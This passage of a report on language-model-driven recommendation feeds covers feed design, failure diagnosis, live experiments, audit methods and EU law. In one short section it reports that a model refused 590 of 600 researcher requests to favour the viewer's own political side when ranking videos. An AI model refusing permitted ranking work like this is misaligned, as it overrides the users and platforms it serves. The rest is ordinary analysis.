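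Comparing every possible list is impractical, because there are about 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 posts from 500. A simple shortcut fills one place at a time, always taking the best remaining post from the group furthest behind its target. The system also has to settle what the request leaves open, such as how to count a report on the town's football club, which belongs to both groups. "Half" could mean half the posts or half the viewing time, on one screen or over a whole day. If it applies to a day, the system has to keep track of what it showed before the last refresh. Retrieval must also supply enough local stories, or the feed will have to include weak ones or miss the target.

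A language model can choose the list itself. *AgentRecommender* (2026) describes a program that works on the user's side, without access to the platform's ranker. The model picks a promising item, looks at what the platform recommends alongside it, and repeats this to build a pool. It then selects a final list from the pool that meets the user's conditions. The model can consider all the items together, but it has only their names and must estimate their other attributes from its own knowledge or a search. Ordinary code should also count the groups afterwards, since counting is easy to check.

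Variety raises the same problem over a longer period. In one PersonaMem-v3 task, a model makes repeated recommendations around one interest and should move on to something new after a few rounds. Scores ranged from 59.8 to 84.7. Each recommendation might look fine on its own, so a test of single posts would miss the repetition.

### Finding the step that failed

Different errors can look alike in a feed. If races keep appearing after "no racing", the system may have misread the exclusion, or it may have interpreted it correctly, but a high engagement score outweighed the match score. The table lists the most likely cause of each symptom. Users often don't have access to the stored rules, candidates or scores that some of the checks require.

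| Symptom in the feed | Step that probably failed | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An excluded subject becomes more common after the instruction | Retrieval matched the words in the exclusion | Repeat the search without the exclusion and see whether those posts become rarer |
| A few excluded posts still appear | Filtering, because of a loose threshold or a poor description of the post | Compare the post with the description the model received |
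| Harmless posts disappear | Interpretation gave the exclusion too wide a scope | Test the stored rule on a few borderline posts |
| "Less" removes everything | Interpretation turned a soft request into a filter, or the penalty was too large | See whether the posts failed a filter or only ranked too low |
| The subject is right but the tone is wrong | Matching judged only the topic | Ask the model about tone alone for ten of the posts |
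| Posts meet some conditions and fail others | Matching let one condition make up for another | Score each condition separately |
| Suitable posts sink when the instruction gets longer | Combining the scores, because extra conditions lowered every match score | Rank by match score alone and see whether the posts return to the top |
| Part of a request has no effect | Interpretation accepted something the system can't do | Find out whether the system has the data that the request needs |
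| An old interest keeps returning | Memory kept an expired preference | Look for it in the profile, then delete it and refresh |
| An exclusion works for weeks and then stops | Memory lost the instruction, or the engagement score outweighed it | See whether the instruction is still in the profile |
| Every post fits but the mix is wrong | Selection scored posts one at a time | Count the posts in each group over several screens |
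| A requested subject hardly appears | Retrieval fetched too few suitable candidates | Search the app for the subject and compare the results with the candidates |

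## Do instructed feeds serve people better?

A feed can follow a person's instructions exactly and still leave them no better off. A viewer who asks for bicycle repair videos may enjoy them, or she may wish she had spent the evening working on her bicycle. To find out whether instructions help, researchers have to compare people whose feeds follow instructions with similar people whose feeds don't. Two companies have published live experiments that do this.

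### Two live experiments

Xu and colleagues tested Meta's Shape Your Feed on a random share of the company's adult users in the United States and Canada. The test ran for several months so that the novelty would wear off. Nobody typed an instruction. When people gave feedback on a post, they could tap either a fixed option such as "spam" or one of several reasons written by the system's model, which for the bicycle-crash compilation might be "less crash footage". The comparison group had only the fixed options and the ordinary ranker.

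They also gave some people the new options without the reranking. The table shows how each version differed from the ordinary feed.

| Measure | New options only | New options and reranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16% |

All four changes were statistically significant for the full system, but only the rise in clicks was significant with the options alone. Better options therefore drew more feedback but didn't noticeably improve the feed until the ranker acted on it. The comparison also helps rule out the possibility that dislikes fell because people were tapping the new options instead of the dislike button. In that case, dislikes should have fallen just as much with the options alone.

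The improvements are small. On average, someone who would have disliked 100 posts disliked about 97. But the averages appear to include people who never tapped an option, so the effect on those who did could be much larger. If the people who tapped an option accounted for a fifth of all dislikes and nobody else's changed, their dislikes would have fallen by about 14%. Xu and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many used the options, so readers can't check this.

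When both types of option were on the screen, people chose the model-written ones 76% of the time. This suggests that specific reasons suit people better than "spam", but it doesn't show how well people would do with an empty text box. Someone who taps a ready-made reason doesn't have to find the words, and can't ask for something the system can't do. The test therefore leaves out many of the problems that free-text instructions cause, although the same system processes both kinds of input. All the researchers work for Meta, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

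A shopping platform has tested RecBot, which lets shoppers type free-text commands to the homepage product feed (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*). One language-model component identifies what the shopper wants and doesn't want, and separates strict conditions, such as "under $50", from looser preferences. Another chooses the tools that filter and rescore the products.

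In a three-month live test, negative feedback fell by 0.71% and the variety of product categories people clicked on rose by 1.44%. Shoppers also put 1.28% more in their carts, and sales value rose by 1.40%. About 57% of the commands on the platform were about things people didn't want, which a system that handles only requests for "more" would miss.

This is better evidence about written instructions than Meta's test, but it comes from a shop. Higher sales are also hard to interpret, because they may mean that shoppers found what they asked for, such as a suitable lamp under $50, or that the feed led them to buy more things they didn't need. The measures Tang and colleagues define for the live test don't include returns or shoppers' opinions of what they bought. Ten of the 15 researchers work for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, so this evidence also comes largely from people with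 a stake in the result.

### What film fans thought

The published results of both live tests are based on people's behavior. In their CTRL-Rec study, Carroll and colleagues instead asked 19 Letterboxd users for their opinions. Each user had eight minutes to look for films with genre and decade filters, and another eight with the same filters plus written requests. The order varied between users. The initial recommendations were based on each user's film ratings.

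The first four rows of the table are average ratings on a seven-point scale. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were really the same.

| Measure | With written requests | Filters only | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.046 |
| Easy to express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.0002 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.046 |
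| Took a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.634 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | 0.825 |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15% | 0.016 |

The improvement in expressing preferences is large and convincing. The p-values for control and satisfaction are much closer to the usual cutoff of 0.05. These two results remain significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Carroll and colleagues used, but would not after a stricter one that divides the cutoff by the number of measures. Participants also knew which version had the new feature, and some were personal contacts of the researchers, so politeness or enthusiasm may have raised the ratings.

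People were no more likely to mark a film as interesting when they could write requests. The small difference in the table nearly disappears among films they hadn't already watched. They marked about 16.8% of those as interesting with written requests and 16.5% without. Carroll and colleagues conclude that written requests didn't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate change in either direction.

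Because the control weight of 0.995 gave past behaviour little effect, the study doesn't show how satisfied people would be if their instructions and their clicks counted equally. Films are also a more favourable test than social media posts, because people usually choose a film deliberately and then spend two hours on it, whereas they may scroll past a hundred posts without choosing any of them. The study didn't check whether participants watched or enjoyed the films they had found.

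### What a prompt can do to political recommendations

Instructions can also affect which political views people see. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) examined this using the YouTube viewing histories of US adults from 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed the histories and saved the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each one. The researchers kept 9,848 sequences from 97 people that had plenty of political content. Each sequence had ten watched videos and 30 recommendations.

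Three language models then reranked the recommendations. One prompt told them to rank the videos by how well they matched the viewer's recent history. A second prompt also told them to include legitimate viewpoints from across the political spectrum and to move conspiratorial, extremist or misleading videos down. The researchers compared these rankings with YouTube's own order and with a ranking by embeddings, which put the videos most similar to the history first.

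The figures below are for the 5,965 sequences with right-leaning histories, because too few sequences had left-leaning histories for reliable estimates. Each figure is the chance that a video of the given type ranks above a video not of that type, so 0.5 means no preference. Ranges cover the three models.

| Ranking | Same topic as the history | Same political side | Conspiratorial or extremist |
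| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube's order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embeddings | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Prompt to match the history | 0.57–0.61 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Prompt with added instructions | 0.54–0.55 | 0.13–0.24 lower than the row above | 0.24–0.43 |

Telling a model to personalise gave viewers more of their usual topics, but also more content from their own political side. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen3.8, also moved conspiratorial and extremist videos up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, and Ghasemian and colleagues suspect that its built-in restrictions are the reason.

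Adding a few sentences to the prompt reversed much of this. With the second prompt, all three models ranked conspiratorial and extremist videos lower than YouTube had, and still matched the viewer's topics slightly better. But the political range near the top of the list was no wider than YouTube's, so the request for diverse viewpoints only made up for the narrowing the first prompt caused.

The labels for conspiratorial and extremist content are rough. GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and 38% of the videos it flagged were false positives when checked against human judgments. The human annotators also often disagreed with one another. Under the second prompt, the models are also supposed to demote almost exactly the content these labels describe, which makes it easier to do well on this measure.

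The study can't show what people would ask for or how they would respond to the new rankings, because researchers wrote both prompts and no viewer saw the results. It is more informative about the hidden prompts that a platform adds to its users' requests. If the platform tells its model to fill gaps in an instruction by matching the viewer's history, someone who asks only for "more news" could get a more one-sided feed without wanting one.

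A model may also refuse a political instruction. In a separate test with artificial viewing histories, a third prompt told the models to favour videos from the viewer's political side. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of these 600 requests. Whether a user who asks for commentary from one party gets the same refusal might depend on which model the platform uses.

### Do people narrow their own feeds?

People who can write their own rules could exclude every opinion they dislike. The closest test of this worry used sliders instead of written instructions. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 American voters online in late 2021 and had them vote up or down on 30 political news articles, which took about an hour. Half of them could also see and change which topics and political positions the system was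 favouring. Everyone's recommendations were initially based on a questionnaire about their views.

The researchers scored the diversity of each person's recommendations from 0, when every article had the same political position, to 1, when articles were split equally among five positions from far left to far right. Diversity fell by 0.17 for people with sliders and by 0.16 for people without them, so having control neither prevented the narrowing nor made it worse overall.

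The sliders seem to have had more effect on how extreme the articles were, measured from 0 for centrist to 2 for the far left or right. People with sliders whose recommendations started out moderately or very extreme moved about 0.4 points towards milder articles. Those who started with the mildest recommendations moved 0.15 points towards more extreme ones, while similar people without sliders moved 0.12 points towards the centre. These comparisons involve only about 17 people per group, and no difference between people with and without sliders meets the stricter significance cutoff that Liu and colleagues give to allow for testing four measures.

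A feed can become milder and less diverse at the same time. A feed with two articles from each of the five positions scores 1 for diversity and 1.2 for extremeness, while a feed of ten centrist articles scores 0 on both. Someone who moves from a partisan feed to a centrist one may like the change, but she also sees fewer points of view. So whether instructions "narrow" a feed depends on what the researchers measure.

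Other evidence on discovery is more encouraging. The Letterboxd users saw fewer films they already knew when they could write requests, and one said CTRL-Rec took him to "the outer regions" of the usual recommendations. RecBot's shoppers clicked on more categories, and Meta's users spent slightly more time on new interests, though the exact meaning depends on how that measure works. These results don't show whether people see a wider range of opinions, because someone can discover new films and products without reading a political argument she disagrees with. The study of young adults and news did cover opinions and found little narrowing, but its participants were building feeds for fictional people.

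Narrowing a feed isn't always a failure. Someone who asks for only bicycle repair has presumably got what she wanted, and she can find other things elsewhere. The objection to narrowing is stronger when a person filters out one side of an election, since other people have to live with the government she helps choose. People who put personal choice first would let her do it anyway, while others would have the platform keep some opposing views in her feed. More data on diversity won't settle that disagreement, but it would help to know how many people write such instructions and how long they keep them.

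### Regret, well-being and knowledge

Dislikes and satisfaction ratings record how people feel at the time. A viewer may dislike none of the videos she sees and still regret the two hours she spent on them. To measure regret, researchers would have to ask her the next day, and none of the studies described here included such a follow-up. They also didn't measure well-being or test whether people who asked for informative posts knew more about the subject afterwards.

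Evidence on long-term use is also missing. The Compass study lasted ten days, and the GPT-5 interview study measured satisfaction only once. Meta's test was long enough to show whether people stayed on the platform, but Xu and colleagues don't report this. Early results can reverse, as they did when YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower.

Outside researchers can run longer tests without a platform's help. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues built a browser extension that can reorder and add posts in people's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five new rankers or to a comparison group. These rankers didn't follow people's own instructions, but a similar extension could give each participant a feed based on their written instructions and survey them months later.

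Keeping people in such a study is difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. With a seventh of participants assigned to each ranker, only about 750 people per ranker remained, which may be too few to detect changes as small as those in Meta's test. If people who dislike their instructed feed are more likely to remove the extension, results from those who remain will make the feed look better than it is.

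## How can anyone check that an instruction was obeyed?

A viewer who has written "no racing" can count the racing posts in her feed, but she won't learn much from the count. Suppose one post in five was about racing before she wrote the instruction. If it had no effect, a batch of 20 posts would contain two or fewer racing posts about one time in five, by chance. If it cut racing to 12% of her feed, she would still see four or more racing posts in a batch about one time in five. The supply of posts also changes, because racing videos become rarer when the season ends. She would need to compare her feed with the one she would have had without the instruction, which the app doesn't show her.

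### Controls that satisfy people without working

User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a control works. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found in *The illusion of control* that people were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, even if the controls did nothing useful. One was a "popularity" slider that shuffled the posts at random. When a feed didn't match what people expected from their settings, they often blamed themselves.

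*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the top two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, while the fake slider in the 2018 study added about 1 point. A follow-up with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

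One possible explanation is that the 2018 study showed only ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider was useful for bringing up new ones. In the later study, people could see more posts by scrolling. Only about 30% of those with a slider used it, and the small gain in satisfaction appeared among them. Hsu and colleagues think the gain came from people's expectations of the slider.

A text box might raise expectations more than a slider does, particularly if the app replies that it has understood, but neither study tested this. Even a small placebo effect matters for the user studies of written requests because their participants usually knew which version had the new feature. An audit can avoid this problem by counting posts instead of asking people how they feel.

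### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

The largest independent test of feed controls covers YouTube's older feedback buttons. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit foundation behind the Firefox browser, published results from 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, such as "Not interested", except in a randomly chosen control group, where it sent nothing.

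For Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, research assistants compared rejected videos with later recommendations and labeled about 40,000 pairs as too similar or not. The study reports that the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of the recommendations that were too similar to a rejected video.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* and got very different results. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, then used a single method 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations.

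| Feedback | Bad recommendations prevented for volunteers | Fall in the topic's share of automated accounts' homepages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% to 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked |

The two studies measured different things. An automated account that clicks "Not interested" whenever its topic appears, and watches nothing in between, gives YouTube a much clearer signal than a volunteer who rejects one video and keeps watching similar ones. Liu and his co-authors also counted a whole topic, while Mozilla looked for videos similar to the rejected one. The 88% in Liu's study applies only to the homepage, and none of the methods significantly reduced the topic among the suggestions beside a video. The homepage figures are rough, since each combination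 of topic and method rests on 50 recommendations. The studies suggest that the button can work for someone unusually persistent but does little for most people.

YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez disputed Mozilla's reading, according to Mezha.Media. She said that the study didn't account for how the controls were designed, and that they "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints". This is a fair objection to counting every similar video as a failure. YouTube doesn't promise that "Not interested" will remove a topic, and it may have good reasons not to remove one after a single click. The objection would be much weaker for a written control, because someone who types "no racing" has named the topic.

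"Don't recommend channel" is a more specific instruction, so it is easier to check. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that the rejected channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% among people whose feedback reached YouTube. The button cut the channel's share of recommendations by about three-quarters, but most people would expect it to remove the channel entirely. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

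Bad recommendations became rarer over the weeks even in Mozilla's control group, whose button did nothing, and the working buttons' own effect didn't change significantly. Without the control group, a volunteer could easily have mistaken the decline for a button slowly taking effect.

### Copying an account on TikTok

Two accounts are easiest to compare if they have the same viewing history. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied a TikTok account's history by recording what the app reported about its viewing and sending the same reports from new accounts. In a test with cooking videos, the feeds of four copies contained about as much cooking as the original's, and far more than the feeds of new accounts without that history.

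The researchers then had copies of one cooking account behave differently. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". The last figure wasn't significantly different from the share that accounts with no interest in cooking received.

In the main experiment, which covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, accounts gave negative feedback for 200 videos. Some then started watching the topic again, while their copies kept giving the feedback. When the feedback was skipping, the topic came back significantly more often for the accounts that resumed watching than for their copies in 11 of 15 runs. When it was "Not interested", this happened in 5 of 15 runs.

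The other ten runs don't prove that "Not interested" lasts, because Kaplan and colleagues used a strict test on 200 videos per account. If the account that continued the feedback saw 10 videos on the topic and the one that stopped saw 24, the difference would fall just short of significance. The topic's return also may not be a fault. Someone who starts watching betting videos again may have changed their mind, or may be trying to quit and have had a bad evening. A written instruction could settle this if the platform kept it in force until the person removed it.

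These audits tested buttons and viewing habits. No one seems to have published a comparable independent audit of typed instructions yet, for example on Threads, Instagram or YouTube. Most features that accept typed instructions are less than a year old.

### Auditing a written instruction

The same methods would work for text. An auditor testing "no racing" would first write down what counts as racing, including borderline cases such as a repair video filmed at a race. Otherwise the definition could shift once results come in.

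Next, the auditor creates pairs of accounts with the same history, checks that their feeds contain similar amounts of racing, and gives the instruction to one randomly chosen account in each pair. Both accounts must then behave identically, for example by watching every post for five seconds, so that differences in behaviour don't also affect the feeds. Other accounts could receive an unrelated instruction, such as "no gardening", to test whether typing anything at all changes the feed. This would be especially useful on Threads, where a Dear Algo request is itself a public post.

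People who don't know which account a post came from should label the posts. A model can do it more cheaply, but its mistakes make the effect look smaller. Suppose it recognises 80% of posts about races and wrongly labels 5% of other posts as being about races. A real fall from 20% to 12% would then look like a fall from 20% to 14%. The auditor shouldn't label posts with the model that ranked them, since it would repeat the same mistakes.

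The simplest measure is the compliance rate, the share of posts shown that obey the instruction. If the instruction is "no racing" and 12% of the posts are races, the rate is 88%. The difference between this rate and that of a control account with no instruction is more informative. If the control account's rate is 80%, the difference is 8 percentage points. For a subject that makes up 2% of the feed, an instruction that had no effect would still score 98%. The auditor should also count the repair videos, because an empty feed would also contain no racing.

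Repeated measurements show how long the instruction takes to work (its delay) and how much of its effect later disappears (its decay). *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) is a model for this because its automated accounts logged in daily for 15 days. The figures below are invented.

| Day | Races in the control feed | Races in the instructed feed | Difference |
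| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 3 | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| 14 | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| 30 | 13% | 11% | 2 points |

By day 30, the instruction had lost most of its effect, but races had become rarer for everyone. Someone who saw only the instructed feed would therefore think that the instruction was working better than ever.

### How many posts an audit needs

The number of posts to label depends mostly on the size of the change the auditor wants to detect. For two equally large groups of posts, the usual approximation is:

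n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of posts in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of unwanted posts without and with the instruction. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance that the audit would detect a real change of this size.

Detecting a fall from 20% to 12% takes about 325 posts in each group (7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) / 0.0064). Detecting a smaller fall, from 20% to 18%, would take about 6,000 in each group.

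The formula assumes that posts are independent, but posts in one feed are correlated. A ranker that predicts an account likes cycling will show it many cycling posts, so the 200th post from that account adds less information than the first post from another. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of posts per account and ρ is the correlation between posts from the same account. The table uses an invented but modest correlation of 0.05.

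| Posts per account | Multiplier | Posts needed in each group | Accounts needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.95 | 634 | 32 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 3,559 | 18 |

Labeling 20 posts from each of 32 accounts takes less than a fifth of the work of labeling 200 posts from each of 18 accounts. Comparing each account with its matched partner can reduce the number of accounts and posts needed, because some of what the posts in one feed have in common also appears in the partner's feed.

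This is still too much work for most users, and researchers who do it may face legal trouble because platforms often forbid automated accounts. Mozilla has asked lawmakers to protect this kind of research.

### What platforms could disclose

A platform could make many of these checks unnecessary by running its ranker twice on the same candidates, with and without the instruction. This comparison would be more exact than any an outside auditor could make. The platform could then tell the viewer, for example, that "no racing" had removed six posts from today's feed and moved nine others.

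The most useful thing to show first is the system's stored interpretation of the instruction, with its date, expiry and scope, so that the viewer can correct a misreading. The instruction's weight is harder to explain, because a figure such as 0.3 means little to most people. Users would learn more from a sentence such as "this usually moves a matching post up about ten places", while researchers would also want the number and the formula.

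The app could also say whether each post appeared because of the instruction, past behaviour or both. Labels on Threads and Instagram already do part of this when someone asks for more of something. For exclusions, the viewer needs a list of removed posts to check when she suspects a mistake. These explanations should come from the scores that placed or removed the post. If a language model writes them afterwards, it can easily produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the ranking.

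Disclosure helps with audits but can't replace them, because a platform can describe its system wrongly or leave things out. Hsu and colleagues recall that Facebook once offered a setting to share data with "Friends Only" but still passed the data to apps those friends used. The lawsuit that followed ended in a $5 billion settlement.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) are relevant here. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The explanation must be in plain language and include which criteria matter most and why. Platforms must also describe any options people have for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several ways to order content, it must let people switch between them at any time, directly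 from the part of the app where the ranking appears.

A written instruction is probably one of these options, so a platform that offers it should describe it. But the article doesn't require platforms to offer text controls, publish a control weight or show that an instruction worked.

Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement, but a feed that combines an instruction with the person's clicks almost certainly can't.

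Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data from the same large companies. Regulators can ask a company to explain how its recommender system works and how the company tests it. Approved researchers can request internal data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or to public health, and what companies do about them. Researchers would have a good case for studying whether "no gambling" works for teenagers, but a weak one for studying instructions about bicycle racing. They can also use a simpler procedure to seek access to public data for the same purposes, but that data wouldn't show what a particular person's feed contained.

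Courts and regulators have touched on these duties but have not yet tested a written instruction. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make it easier for people in the Netherlands to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal. The court's reasoning could matter for text controls, since an instruction that lapses without notice causes a similar problem. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

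The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 report *Better Feeds* goes further than the law. It calls on platforms to publish the data their rankers use and the weights they assign to it, to run experiments lasting at least a year in which some users don't receive changes to the ranking, and to have independent auditors check the results. Testing written instructions this way would need care, because a platform that accepted people's instructions and secretly ignored them would be giving them a placebo control. It could instead offer the feature to a random group first and compare them with people still waiting for it.
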